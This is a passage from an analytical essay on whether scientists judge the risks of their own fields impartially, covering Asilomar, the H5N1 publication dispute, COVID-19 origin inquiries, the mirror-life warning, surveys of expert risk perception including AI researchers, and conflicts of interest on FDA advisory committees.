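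In July 1974 the committee published a letter in three journals asking scientists everywhere to stop experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or join genes from animal viruses to DNA that bacteria can copy. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the method, also signed it. The signatories were halting some of their own work in a fast-moving field, where less scrupulous researchers might overtake them. But they meant the pause to last only until an international meeting a few months later, and it didn't cover most research in the field. Commercial plans also went ahead. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method that November, and in 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies.

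The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Three working groups had assessed the hazards beforehand. The roughly 140 participants, most of them molecular biologists, agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger: ordinary laboratory practice for the safest experiments, special rooms and weakened bacteria for riskier ones, and no work on a few. *Trust in Science*, which compares the episode with later debates on gene editing, describes the original ban as having been refined and partly lifted.

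Berg seems to have chosen most of the delegates personally. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* points out that they did not include Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist and expert on biological warfare who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up American biological weapons. Meselson's absence fitted the agenda, since Baltimore told the opening session that the meeting would not cover biological weapons or the genetic alteration of human beings. Yet the treaty banning biological weapons came into force only a month later, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) recall in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. Much of the public also thought of genetic engineering as a way to redesign people. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* quotes a 1975 *New York Times* article that mentioned "armies of obedient slaves". By keeping to laboratory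 accidents, the organisers chose the question the delegates were best able to answer, and probably the one they could most easily agree on.

In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the agreement into guidelines with the help of an advisory committee that later gained public members. The guidelines applied to institutions that took federal money, and others adopted them voluntarily. *Pathogen Security* credits the scientists with avoiding restrictive legislation by acting first, so they also benefited from their restraint.

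From 1978 NIH relaxed the rules in stages, and by the early 1980s most routine gene splicing needed no approval from the agency. By then Watson had decided that the whole alarm was unjustified. The relaxation does not show that the pause was a mistake, because researchers could test parts of the danger directly, for instance by checking whether weakened laboratory bacteria survived in the human gut, and they lifted restrictions as the results came in. Wilson's worry that a pause becomes permanent when no safe test exists therefore did not apply. NIH did not propose replacing the framework until August 2026. *Request for Comment* (2026) describes the proposed policy, which would cover all biological hazards and drop some requirements for low-risk work.

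### The bird flu papers

In 2011 the main issue was deliberate misuse, which the Asilomar organisers had set aside. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. Fouchier called the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

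Both teams had already submitted papers to journals when the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, reviewed them. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* describes a board of 25 voting members from fields including microbiology, public health, law enforcement and scientific publishing, plus non-voting officials from 15 federal agencies. The board was much broader than Berg's committee or the Brookhaven panel, but it was still not detached from the research, because it was affiliated with NIH, which had funded both studies.

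In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that the journals should publish the two papers only without the details needed to repeat the work. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the board was mainly concerned that someone might use the results to do harm, and did not think the benefits to medicine or wild bird monitoring justified that risk. Laboratory accidents were a secondary concern. The following month about 40 flu researchers announced a voluntary pause on this type of experiment. The pause lasted a year.

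The board reversed itself within four months. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) in Geneva produced a letter from 22 scientists and health officials in 11 countries, who wanted the papers published in full. Fouchier and Kawaoka both attended. The US government then asked the board to look at revised manuscripts with new information on how the viruses spread. In March the board unanimously backed publishing Kawaoka's paper, and backed publishing Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6.

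The members changed their minds for at least two reasons. They now thought the viruses were less dangerous than they had first seemed, and their earlier advice had proved unworkable. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes Ken Berns, a geneticist on the board, as saying that "they couldn't make redaction work", because no agency was willing to pass the missing details to the scientists who needed them. A board that thinks a paper is too dangerous to publish but has no practical way to restrict it may well persuade itself to approve publication.

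Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, voted against full publication of Fouchier's paper. He thought that even the revised manuscripts would directly help others to repeat the experiments, and *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes his continued objections after the vote. In a letter to NIH that soon leaked, he complained that officials had designed the March meeting to produce the result it did. The outside experts who briefed the board, he wrote, had a conflict of interest because their laboratories did similar research and the board's decision would affect them. Rules on conflicts of interest often overlook such witnesses, and a panel can exclude everyone with a stake from its membership but still depend on those people for its facts.

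### The assessment that followed

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding research that might make influenza and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous. Scientists call this "gain-of-function" research, meaning work that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. NIH paid Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, to assess the risks and benefits, and asked the NSABB to oversee the study and draw conclusions from it.

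Gryphon's report of about a thousand pages compared the altered viruses with natural ones. It did not estimate the absolute chance of a pandemic, because reliable data on laboratory accidents were too scarce. It quantified the risks but described the benefits mostly in words, so readers could not compare the two numerically. In 2016 the NSABB concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. The government lifted the pause the next year and set up a review group in the health department. The group examined only a handful of projects and did not publish its members' names.

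A broader policy followed in 2024. Critics told Reason (2025) that it still let funding agencies such as NIH decide which experiments deserved the tougher review. The policy was due to start in May 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*), but President Trump ordered a replacement that month. NIH withdrew its instructions for applying the 2024 policy and announced that it would suspend existing projects (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*).

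The United States Government (2026) published the replacement on 20 July. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which covers seven kinds of outcome, such as making a germ more transmissible or recreating an extinct one, wherever these could do serious harm to society. The ban extends to all biological agents, with no fixed list of germs. Doubtful projects go through these steps:

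1. The lead researcher decides whether a proposed project is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function research, and confirms the decision in writing.
2. If it might be, the researcher and a committee at the same institution weigh the risks and benefits and write a plan to keep the work within the rules. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest.
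3. A single national review board examines the plan and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
4. The agency that would fund the project decides.

Review therefore still starts with self-assessment. If a researcher wrongly answers "no", the project reaches the board only if the funding agency notices the error or an audit finds it. The board may check up to a quarter of these negative answers each year. An institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years over a false answer, which discourages dishonesty but also encourages people to avoid harmless work that looks doubtful. The threshold for review also depends on insiders, because a project counts as potentially dangerous if people with the relevant expertise would expect a bad outcome with "non-trivial likelihood".

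The policy requires the national board to name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, but it does not define a conflict. Most American microbiologists hold federal grants or hope to get them. Counting this as a conflict would leave few qualified people, but allowing it could mean that members judge the projects of competitors or friends. The funding agencies also set up the board. Moving oversight outside those agencies would require Congress to act, as Reason noted before the policy appeared.

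Scientists have criticised the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research for different reasons. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks it could be too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, sees it as an attempt to frighten people away from infectious disease research in general. Both spoke in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article republished by the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu). About half of the 40 projects suspended since 2025 involve tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease research centre, that the country should spend money on safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight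 of foreign collaboration*).

The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson calls the policy excellent. In *Headwinds and harm*, he describes resistance from researchers as the one constant in the dispute, and challenges them to name a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine that came from dangerous gain-of-function work. The challenge is fair, although opponents can reply that the definition is so broad that it also covers other kinds of research.

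The agencies had until mid-October to create the national board and until mid-November to issue guidance. Neither seems to have appeared by early December, and the suspended projects must wait for both.

### Who investigated the origin of COVID-19?

Investigators looking into the origin of COVID-19 had to consider whether research had caused the pandemic. The first outbreak was in Wuhan, which has a leading coronavirus laboratory, the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Many virologists thought the virus had passed to people from animals, and others wanted investigators to examine the laboratory.

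Peter Daszak ran EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that had worked with the Wuhan institute for years and had passed it part of an NIH grant for research on bat coronaviruses. A laboratory origin for the covid-19 virus would have implicated his collaborators and possibly work that his organisation had funded. In February 2020 Daszak helped to organise a statement in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, in which 27 scientists condemned suggestions that the virus did not have a natural origin as conspiracy theories. The signatories declared no competing interests. Sixteen months later the journal invited them to reconsider that declaration, and published a much longer one from Daszak describing EcoHealth's work in China. His new declaration also stated that neither he nor EcoHealth had received money from the People's Republic of China.

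That may well be true, but the main concern is Daszak's interest in his organisation's work and reputation, which was more likely to bias him than a Chinese payment. A form covering only money would have missed most of that interest.

By then he had taken part in two investigations. WHO included him in the international team that went to Wuhan in early 2021, although his ties to the institute were public knowledge. The *Lancet*'s commission on COVID-19 made him head of its task force on the virus's origin. He withdrew from the role in June 2021, and in September the commission's chairman, the economist Jeffrey Sachs, disbanded the task force because other members also had links to EcoHealth. The commission's final report in 2022 treated both a natural and a laboratory origin as possible.

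Daszak was one of the few people outside China who knew the Chinese laboratories, their staff and the viruses they had collected, which was an argument for including him. But the team could have learned all of this by questioning him as a witness. As a member, he helped decide which questions to ask and how to judge the answers.

Removing Daszak would not have fixed the WHO inquiry, because it was a joint study with equal numbers of Chinese and international experts, and the Chinese side controlled the records. The team judged a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", but WHO's director-general said the possibility needed more investigation. *A new definition for global bioethics* quotes a group of outside scientists who complained that the international members "had no power or mandate to act independently of their Chinese colleagues".

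WHO chose the next group more carefully. In October 2021 it proposed 26 members for the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), selected from more than 700 applicants. They came from 26 countries, would serve as individuals, and included specialists in laboratory safety as well as in animal and human disease. WHO gave the public two weeks to comment on the proposed members before confirming them. Daszak was not on the list, but six members of the earlier team were, so critics could still object that those six would be reviewing their own conclusions.

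In June 2025 SAGO reported that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, though not conclusively, and that it could not rule out a laboratory accident. WHO had largely dealt with the complaints about who sat on the panel, but the panel still lacked the evidence it most needed. It had asked China for genetic sequences from early patients, details of animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information on the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories, but China had not supplied them. One member resigned that week and three others withdrew their names from the report.

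### The warning about mirror life

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed components and their proteins from left-handed ones. A "mirror" bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. None exists, and creating one is probably at least a decade away. But immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might also fail to detect it.

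Some biologists had wanted to build a mirror cell. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $3 million for work towards one. Recipients of that grant were among the 38 scientists who publicly called for mirror life never to be created, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. George Church, who had promoted the idea in a book, was also among them. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that early enthusiasts imagined an industrial biology that no natural germ could infect, and thought it would be safe because it was separate from other life.

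In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and cause widespread deadly infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of them had initially been sceptical of the danger. They recommended against permitting or funding research aimed at creating mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. They also argued that someone could fairly easily remove a containment safeguard once a mirror bacterium existed.

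The scientists who warned against creating mirror bacteria had something to lose, but not much. They considered the likely benefits of the bacteria small and thought other methods could provide most of them. They recommended no new restrictions on mirror molecules, which might make longer-lasting drugs, and wanted most research on synthetic cells to continue. Several of them work in these two areas, and giving up a laboratory's current work is much harder than giving up a project that might succeed in the 2030s.

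The question of whether mirror life is dangerous came partly from outside the field. Ornes, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, traces it partly to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that in 2019 began funding the biologist Kevin Esvelt to study biosecurity, including mirror life. Someone on the funder's biosecurity team had suggested looking into the risk.

Some scientists have questioned the warning. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist in Texas, told Scientific American, in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would survive poorly, and he doubted the value of raising an alarm so early. Ting Zhu, who is trying to build a mirror version of the machinery that makes proteins, has stressed that mirror molecules could be useful in medicine and in breaking down plastics.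 Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists weigh the risks of mirror life* reports that Zhu also accepts that there are dangers and thinks some mirror molecules could be hazardous by themselves. His disagreement with the scientists who issued the warning is partly about which research to restrict, since they would not restrict work on those molecules.

The authors invited criticism, and they have also helped organise much of the discussion. They founded the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, whose deputy director, James Smith, was one of the 38. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a symposium in Japan where Smith presented the case by video. The fund asked the National Academies to hold a workshop on the risks, benefits and governance of the field. Matthew Nicotra, another of the 38, co-wrote *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), which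 urges American policymakers to begin work on legislation and treaties.

The people who assessed the risks of the Brookhaven experiment wanted it to go ahead, whereas in the mirror-life debate, people who have staked their reputations on a warning are prominent among those assessing it. Their stake is also an intellectual interest, which a panel on mirror life would need to declare. It doesn't make the warning wrong, and the sceptics have been heard. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the record of the National Academies workshop, lists Ellington on the panel where the organising committee gave its reflections. But *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* observes that most of the discussion has concerned the dangers, and nobody has yet published a case for safety as detailed as the 299-page report behind the warning.

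Official bodies have mostly agreed with the 38 scientists who warned about mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium in 2025, and the American policy of July 2026 bars the use of federal money to create mirror organisms. Some of the warning's supporters argue in Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat* that scientists' restraint will not be enough, because a determined person could use the technology once it exists.

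### Why did some hold back?

Scientists found restraint easiest when most of the work still lay ahead. Nobody had built a mirror cell in 2024, and in 1974 recombinant DNA was so new that few careers depended on it. Fouchier and Kawaoka, however, had already finished and written up their experiments. If they had withheld the details, they would have lost much of the credit for two prominent papers, and a finding that the work was too dangerous might have ended their line of research. The worst finding for Daszak would have been that a project close to his own had killed millions of people.

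It also helped when scientists could choose what to give up. Berg's committee and the scientists who warned about mirror life each proposed limits that left most of their field unrestricted. The flu researchers also chose their own pause, while some of them were still pressing for full publication. They were willing to delay future experiments but not to withhold the results of finished ones, which suggests that scientists' restraint depends more on their situation than on their character.

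Self-interest may not be the whole explanation. Perhaps mirror bacteria are dangerous and nearly useless, while flu experiments help the world prepare for a pandemic. The NSABB drew its members from many fields, and two-thirds of those voting still supported Fouchier's paper. Four cases are too few to tell whether the scientists' reasons were good or merely convenient, especially when those with the most to lose also knew the most about the benefits.

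This history suggests asking insiders early, before they have results, grants and reputations to protect, though they may not raise the question themselves. Ornes reports that in 1992, after another team made the first mirror-image protein, chemists at Purdue University pointed out that escaped mirror organisms would be immune to attack by ordinary life. Twenty-seven years later, the National Science Foundation paid scientists to start designing mirror cells.

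## Do scientists see less danger in their own field than outsiders do?

The physicists and biologists described so far were few and hardly typical of their professions. Since the late 1980s, researchers have surveyed hundreds of experts at a time about radiation, chemicals and, more recently, AI. On most hazards, experts report less danger than the public does, and the experts who work closest to a technology tend to report less than other experts. It is much harder to tell why they see less danger, or whether they are wrong.

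### Radiation

Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers on environmental risks, especially nuclear waste. Life scientists saw more danger in nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented. It is not obvious which of these groups are the insiders. Nuclear power came out of physics and engineering, so the result looks like scientists judging their own field leniently. But biologists also have relevant expertise, because they know what radiation does to a cell if it escapes from a waste store, whereas a physicist may know how the store contains it.

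Employers mattered too, whatever the scientist's field. Scientists at universities and in state or local government saw more danger than those who worked for federal organisations or private research laboratories, or as business consultants. At least four explanations could account for such gaps:

- **Knowledge:** people who work with a technology understand its dangers better, and outsiders exaggerate them.
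- **Selection:** people who think a technology is dangerous avoid working on it.
- **Values:** people disagree about which risks it is fair to impose on others, and this colours their estimates.
- **Interest:** a salary, a grant or a career depends on the technology looking safe.

The gap between scientists with different employers counts against the simplest version of the knowledge explanation, under which two physicists with the same training should agree wherever they work. It does not distinguish among the other three explanations. A physicist at a federal laboratory may have taken the job because radiation never worried her, or may have stopped worrying after ten years there. The employers also had opposing interests, since the federal government had a nuclear programme to run and states might have to take the waste.

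Values are easier to isolate in a later survey about low doses of radiation. Scientists disagree about how small doses affect cancer rates. Doses below some threshold may do almost no harm, the risk may rise in proportion to the dose from zero, or small doses may do more harm than their size suggests. In *From Experts’ Beliefs to Safety Standards*, Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006) showed curves for these three possibilities to 872 scientists and engineers at four US federal laboratories, including two that work on nuclear weapons, and to 865 supporters of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group long critical of nuclear programmes. Everyone surveyed had a master's degree or a doctorate.

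Seventy per cent of the laboratory staff thought the threshold curve was the most likely, compared with 48 per cent of the Union's supporters. But when the researchers asked which curve regulators should assume, about half of each group added a safety margin by choosing a more cautious curve than the one they thought most likely. Fewer than 1 per cent chose a less cautious one.

Among people who believed in the threshold, those with egalitarian views and those who objected to imposing risks without consent were more likely to want the strictest standard. They all thought the same curve was most likely, so disagreement about that cannot explain why they wanted different standards. Values explained some of the difference, but the full statistical model, which also included age, sex and field, explained only about 17 per cent of the variation. Selection can explain the views of the Union's 80,000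 supporters, because people join groups they already agree with. Hardly any of them can have worked for the Union, so pay cannot explain their views.

### Toxicologists and their employers

*Intuitive Toxicology*, a study by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic whose full results appeared in 1992, put the same questions to 170 American toxicologists and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. Part of the difference in their answers came from the toxicologists' far greater knowledge. Toxicologists think in doses, whereas many of the residents treated any exposure to a harmful chemical as almost certain harm. Fewer than half of the residents recognised that exposure to a carcinogen does not make a person likely to get cancer. But the toxicologists were as divided as the public on a basic question in their own field, whether animal tests predict effects in humans.

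Toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as less dangerous than toxicologists in universities and government did. Neil and colleagues called this an affiliation bias, a systematic difference in experts' risk judgements according to who employs them. The term is slightly unfair, because the difference does not show which group is mistaken, if either is.

The clearest difference was that industry toxicologists had somewhat more faith in animal tests than their colleagues did, except when a test found cancer. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two follow-ups. *Intuitive Toxicology II* surveyed 150 Canadian toxicologists in 1993, and *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996) reported on 312 British ones.

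| Percentage who agreed | University | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's (Canada) | 72 | 68 | 68 |
| The same statement (Britain) | 37 | 50 | 52 |
| If a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will in humans (US) | 49 | 53 | 22 |
| The same statement (Canada) | 58 | 56 | 42 |
| The same statement (Britain) | 39 | 35 | 30 |

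In Canada, the three groups trusted animal tests in general about equally. Agreement with the cancer statement was lower than this general trust by 26 points in the industry group, but by only 12 or 13 points in the other two, so a general distrust of animal tests cannot explain the gap. People who wanted to discount bad news about their employer's products would answer this way.

People who had seen many false alarms might also distrust a finding of cancer in animals. Among the British toxicologists, 86 per cent thought that cancer studies in animals overstate the risk to humans because some of the effects occur only at high doses. Industry toxicologists had more experience of testing. In Britain, government toxicologists, who had no products to sell, also trusted the cancer finding less than animal tests in general, by 15 points. That gap was closer to the 22 points among industry toxicologists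 than to the result for academics, who trusted the cancer finding slightly more than animal tests in general.

The Canadian groups also had only 37 to 60 people each, and by a rough calculation, a 16-point gap between groups of that size could easily arise by chance. So could the British gap of 10 points. The evidence for a real effect on this question is mostly the large American gap, along with the fact that the other two gaps are in the same direction.

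Academic and industry toxicologists differ in more than their employer. In Britain, women rated 27 of 29 hazards as riskier than men did, and women made up 38 per cent of the academics but 23 per cent of the industry toxicologists. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to accept the cancer finding, their larger share would raise the academics' figure by only 3 points.

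British academics were also at least 15 percentage points more likely than industry toxicologists to rate suntanning and alcohol as moderate or high risks. Chemical companies have little reason to defend sunbathing, so some of the difference probably comes from selection, meaning the sort of person who takes each job. The Canadian data also give this explanation some support, because toxicologists who thought nuclear power was risky tended to think street drugs were too, although the two have almost nothing in common scientifically.

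Evidence about risk leaves plenty of room for such leanings to affect judgment. In the British survey, Slovic and colleagues gave everyone the same results from four rat and mouse studies of an unnamed chemical and asked how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Only eight of the 312 toxicologists gave the same ratings as the official American panel on all four. In Canada, women and people who feared nuclear power were more likely to see strong evidence in the same results.

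None of these surveys followed the same people from one job to another. If toxicologists' answers changed after they moved from a university to a company, selection would be a much weaker explanation. Studies of drug committees come closer to measuring the effect of money, because they compare members' declared financial ties with their votes.

### Doctors on pesticides, toxicologists on X-rays

Comparing how two professions rate each other's hazards is a more direct test of whether people judge their own field more leniently. *Expert vs. public perception of population health risks in Canada* (Krewski, Turner and colleagues, 2012) reports a 2004 survey in which 75 physicians and 50 toxicologists rated 30 hazards from 1 (almost no risk) to 4 (high risk). Physicians rated medical X-rays (1.66) and vaccines (1.27) lower than toxicologists did (1.95 and 1.51). Toxicologists rated pesticides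 (2.14) and genetically modified food (1.41) lower than physicians did (2.58 and 1.79).

Each profession saw less danger in the things it knew best, so a general difference in anxiety cannot explain the result. Knowledge, selection and interest could each produce this pattern, and the survey cannot distinguish between them. The physicians also may not have been typical, since the researchers sent questionnaires with 1,500 copies of a medical newsletter and got 75 back.

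But the physicians rated depression, a hazard close to their own work, as a greater risk to Canadians than the toxicologists did. Experts as a whole also rated smoking, obesity, inactivity and poverty as more dangerous than the public did, although they saw less risk in most of the 30 hazards. Perhaps professionals see less risk than others do in their tools, but more in the problems they use them on. If so, a specialist in treating outbreaks and a specialist in engineering viruses could differ in predictable ways on a panel reviewing an emerging technology, even if both knew the same virology.

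Krewski and colleagues also describe a review by the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright, who thought the evidence that experts and the public judge risk differently was weak. They suspected that much of the apparent effect of expertise came from social and demographic differences between the groups. For instance, toxicologists are more educated than the public, and in the surveys reported here most of them were men.

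### AI researchers and the public

In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts who had recently spoken or published at AI conferences. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) found that 56 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public.

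The size of the gap depended on the harm. Only 25 per cent of experts were very or extremely worried about job losses, compared with 56 per cent of the public. But 70 per cent of experts were that worried about people getting inaccurate information from AI, slightly more than the public's 66 per cent, and 55 per cent of both groups were that worried about biased decisions. Experts may have worried less about job losses because many did not expect to be harmed by them. Some 76 per cent thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24 per cent of the public.

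*Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) also separated the experts by employer. Sixty per cent of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at companies. The two groups held similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI, so company staff were not just more trusting in general. They may have had reassuring inside knowledge, joined the industry because they already trusted it, or found it uncomfortable to distrust their employers. The question was about trust in companies, not the size of a risk.

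According to Pew Research Center (2025), only 12 per cent of the experts on the list answered, and 40 per cent of the respondents were students. The experts' views differed at least as much by sex as by employment, with 63 per cent of the men expecting AI to be good for the country, compared with 36 per cent of the women.

A smaller survey, conducted in 2025, illustrates how self-interest could affect experts' judgments. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) compared 76 AI practitioners with 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. Thirty-one per cent of practitioners thought companies should be free to train AI on public data without the copyright holders' consent, compared with 4 per cent of the public. Technical knowledge explains this gap less well than it did the one over chemicals, because the question is largely about what is fair to authors and artists. Loakman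 and Lin point to a possible conflict of interest, since easy access to data can help practitioners' pay and careers. Their sample was small and recruited partly through social media, and they grouped academics with company staff.

Experts who agreed to assess AI's dangers in detail gave much gloomier answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which participants give anonymous ratings and reasons, see one another's answers, and can then revise their own. In late 2025, 272 AI experts estimated the chance of a catastrophic outcome from each of 24 risks over five years if nobody took new precautions. They put it at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the risks, and at 21.5 per cent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

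"Catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. This is a far lower threshold than human extinction. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier forecasting tournament's estimate of roughly 3 per cent for extinction this century. Their own figures are averages, so a few very high answers can raise them.

The views of the Delphi experts and the conference speakers may be compatible, since someone can expect AI to benefit the country on balance and still see a 20 per cent chance of a disaster. But a study of AI risks is likely to attract people who already worry about them, just as a technical conference attracts people who like building AI. A government that asked for "AI experts" could therefore get an optimistic panel or a pessimistic one, depending on where it looked. None of these surveys shows whether company staff and academics give different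 odds of a catastrophe, which is what a government choosing the panel would most need to know.

### Can a danger be good for a career?

A stake in the outcome can also make a danger look larger. A university toxicologist may find it easier to win a grant to study a chemical that seems dangerous, and an AI safety researcher may lose funding if people decide that AI is safe. The gap between industry and university toxicologists could arise because the industry group plays risks down, the university group plays them up, or both. A panel that excluded industry scientists for their stake but treated everyone else as neutral would address only part of the problem. Company staff can have mixed incentives too, since warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power to customers.

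The surveys offer only indirect evidence on this. Nearly half of the Union of Concerned Scientists' supporters chose the curve showing small doses of radiation to be almost harmless, although the group was known for its warnings about nuclear risks. Joining the group evidently did not commit them to the most alarming view. But supporters have much less to lose than people whose salaries depend on the danger, and Barke and colleagues did not study the group's staff.

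Saeri and colleagues argue that anonymous answers limited the influence of their experts' private interests. Anonymity does prevent an alarming number from bringing a scientist publicity or trouble with an employer. But it doesn't reduce the influence of beliefs that experts sincerely hold and have built careers on. It also makes it harder for readers to check whether the answers varied with the experts' jobs.

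### Who turns out to be right?

Finding out which group is mistaken means comparing their judgements with better evidence or with what later happened. This is partly possible for radiation. In 2005 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the evidence had strengthened the case for a risk proportional to the dose, with no safe threshold. By that standard, 70 per cent of the laboratory staff had chosen too reassuring a curve, but so had 48 per cent of the Union's supporters. The committee did not settle the matter, and Barke and colleagues stress that uncertainty remained. But nuclear critics had complained beforehand that the committee's nominees favoured looser standards, so its conclusion would be hard to dismiss as alarmism.

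For AI, the best evidence in the insiders' favour is about the speed of progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Both AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record of predicting events in many fields, had expected slower progress than occurred, but the AI experts were closer. A panel without AI researchers would probably have underestimated progress by more.

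Todd's scoring is much weaker evidence about danger. To predict how much harm AI will cause, a forecaster has to know what it can do and also judge whether someone will misuse it or a system will go wrong, whether safeguards will hold, and how far the damage will spread. The answers depend on criminals, regulators, hospitals and armies, which an AI researcher may know little about.

Suppose two researchers both correctly predict the year in which AI becomes able to help design a dangerous virus. One thinks the chance that somebody will use it to start a pandemic is 1 in 10, and the other thinks it is 1 in 1,000. They get the same score for predicting the capability, but their estimates of the danger differ a hundredfold. The superforecasters might be better at estimating the danger even though they were worse at predicting the capability.

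Forecasters can also learn quickly from their mistakes about AI capabilities, because they can check a prediction about next year's systems next year. Nobody gets that kind of practice with global catastrophes. Almost every estimate of the risk makes a year without a catastrophe likely, as with a safe run of a collider, so such a year does little to show which estimate is right.

The Delphi experts' five-year figures are unusual because they can be checked in 2030. If 18 risks each have a 10 per cent chance of turning catastrophic, about two will do so on average, although a single event might count under several headings. But even if the figures are right and the risks are independent, there is a 15 per cent chance that none will. If the risks tend to occur together, that chance is higher.

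## Do financial ties change what expert panels conclude?

Surveys of scientists could not separate the effect of money from the effects of training or temperament. Medicine has better data because members of some expert panels vote publicly and declare their financial ties. Most of the evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs and often consults a committee of outside experts first.

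Before each meeting, members list their shares, patents, grants, and recent consulting and speaking fees on a form. An official reads out a summary at the start of the meeting. The committee then hears from the sponsor (the company behind the drug) and members of the public, and votes on questions such as whether the drug is safe and effective. The FDA does not have to follow the vote, but *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that it usually did between 2010 and 2021.

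Researchers compare panel members' declared ties with their votes to see whether people with a tie to the sponsor favour its drug more often than people without one. They report the difference as a relative risk or an odds ratio. A relative risk is the probability of a yes vote in one group divided by the probability in the other. An odds ratio divides the odds instead, where the odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. On either measure, 1 means no difference, but the odds ratio can be much larger than the relative risk for the same votes. If 84 per cent of one group and 52 per cent of another vote yes, the relative risk is 1.6 and the odds ratio is about 5.

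### The pooled evidence

*Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 studies of whether experts with conflicts of interest recommend drugs and medical devices more often. The studies covered advisory committees and three kinds of medical publication.

| Type of document | Relative risk of a favourable recommendation | 95% interval |
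|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee reports | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Clinical guidelines | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Narrative reviews | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| Opinion pieces | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| All four combined | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

The interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. Each of the four separate intervals includes 1, so chance could explain any one of the results, but all four are in the same direction and the combined interval excludes 1. The reviewers had not planned the combined analysis, and it mixes panels with editorials. For panels, the figure of 1.20 is the better guide, since it compares committees that had at least one conflicted member with committees that had none. Across 17,816 individual votes, conflicted members were 14 per cent more likely to vote for the product (interval 7 to 21 per cent).

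These differences may not be due to the money. Fifteen of the 21 studies had a problem with confounding, because they compared documents that differed in other ways, such as the drug or the patients. For instance, a company with a promising cancer drug may have hired many of the leading specialists as advisers. A committee reviewing that drug would then have more conflicts of interest and more yes votes, even if the money had changed nobody's judgement.

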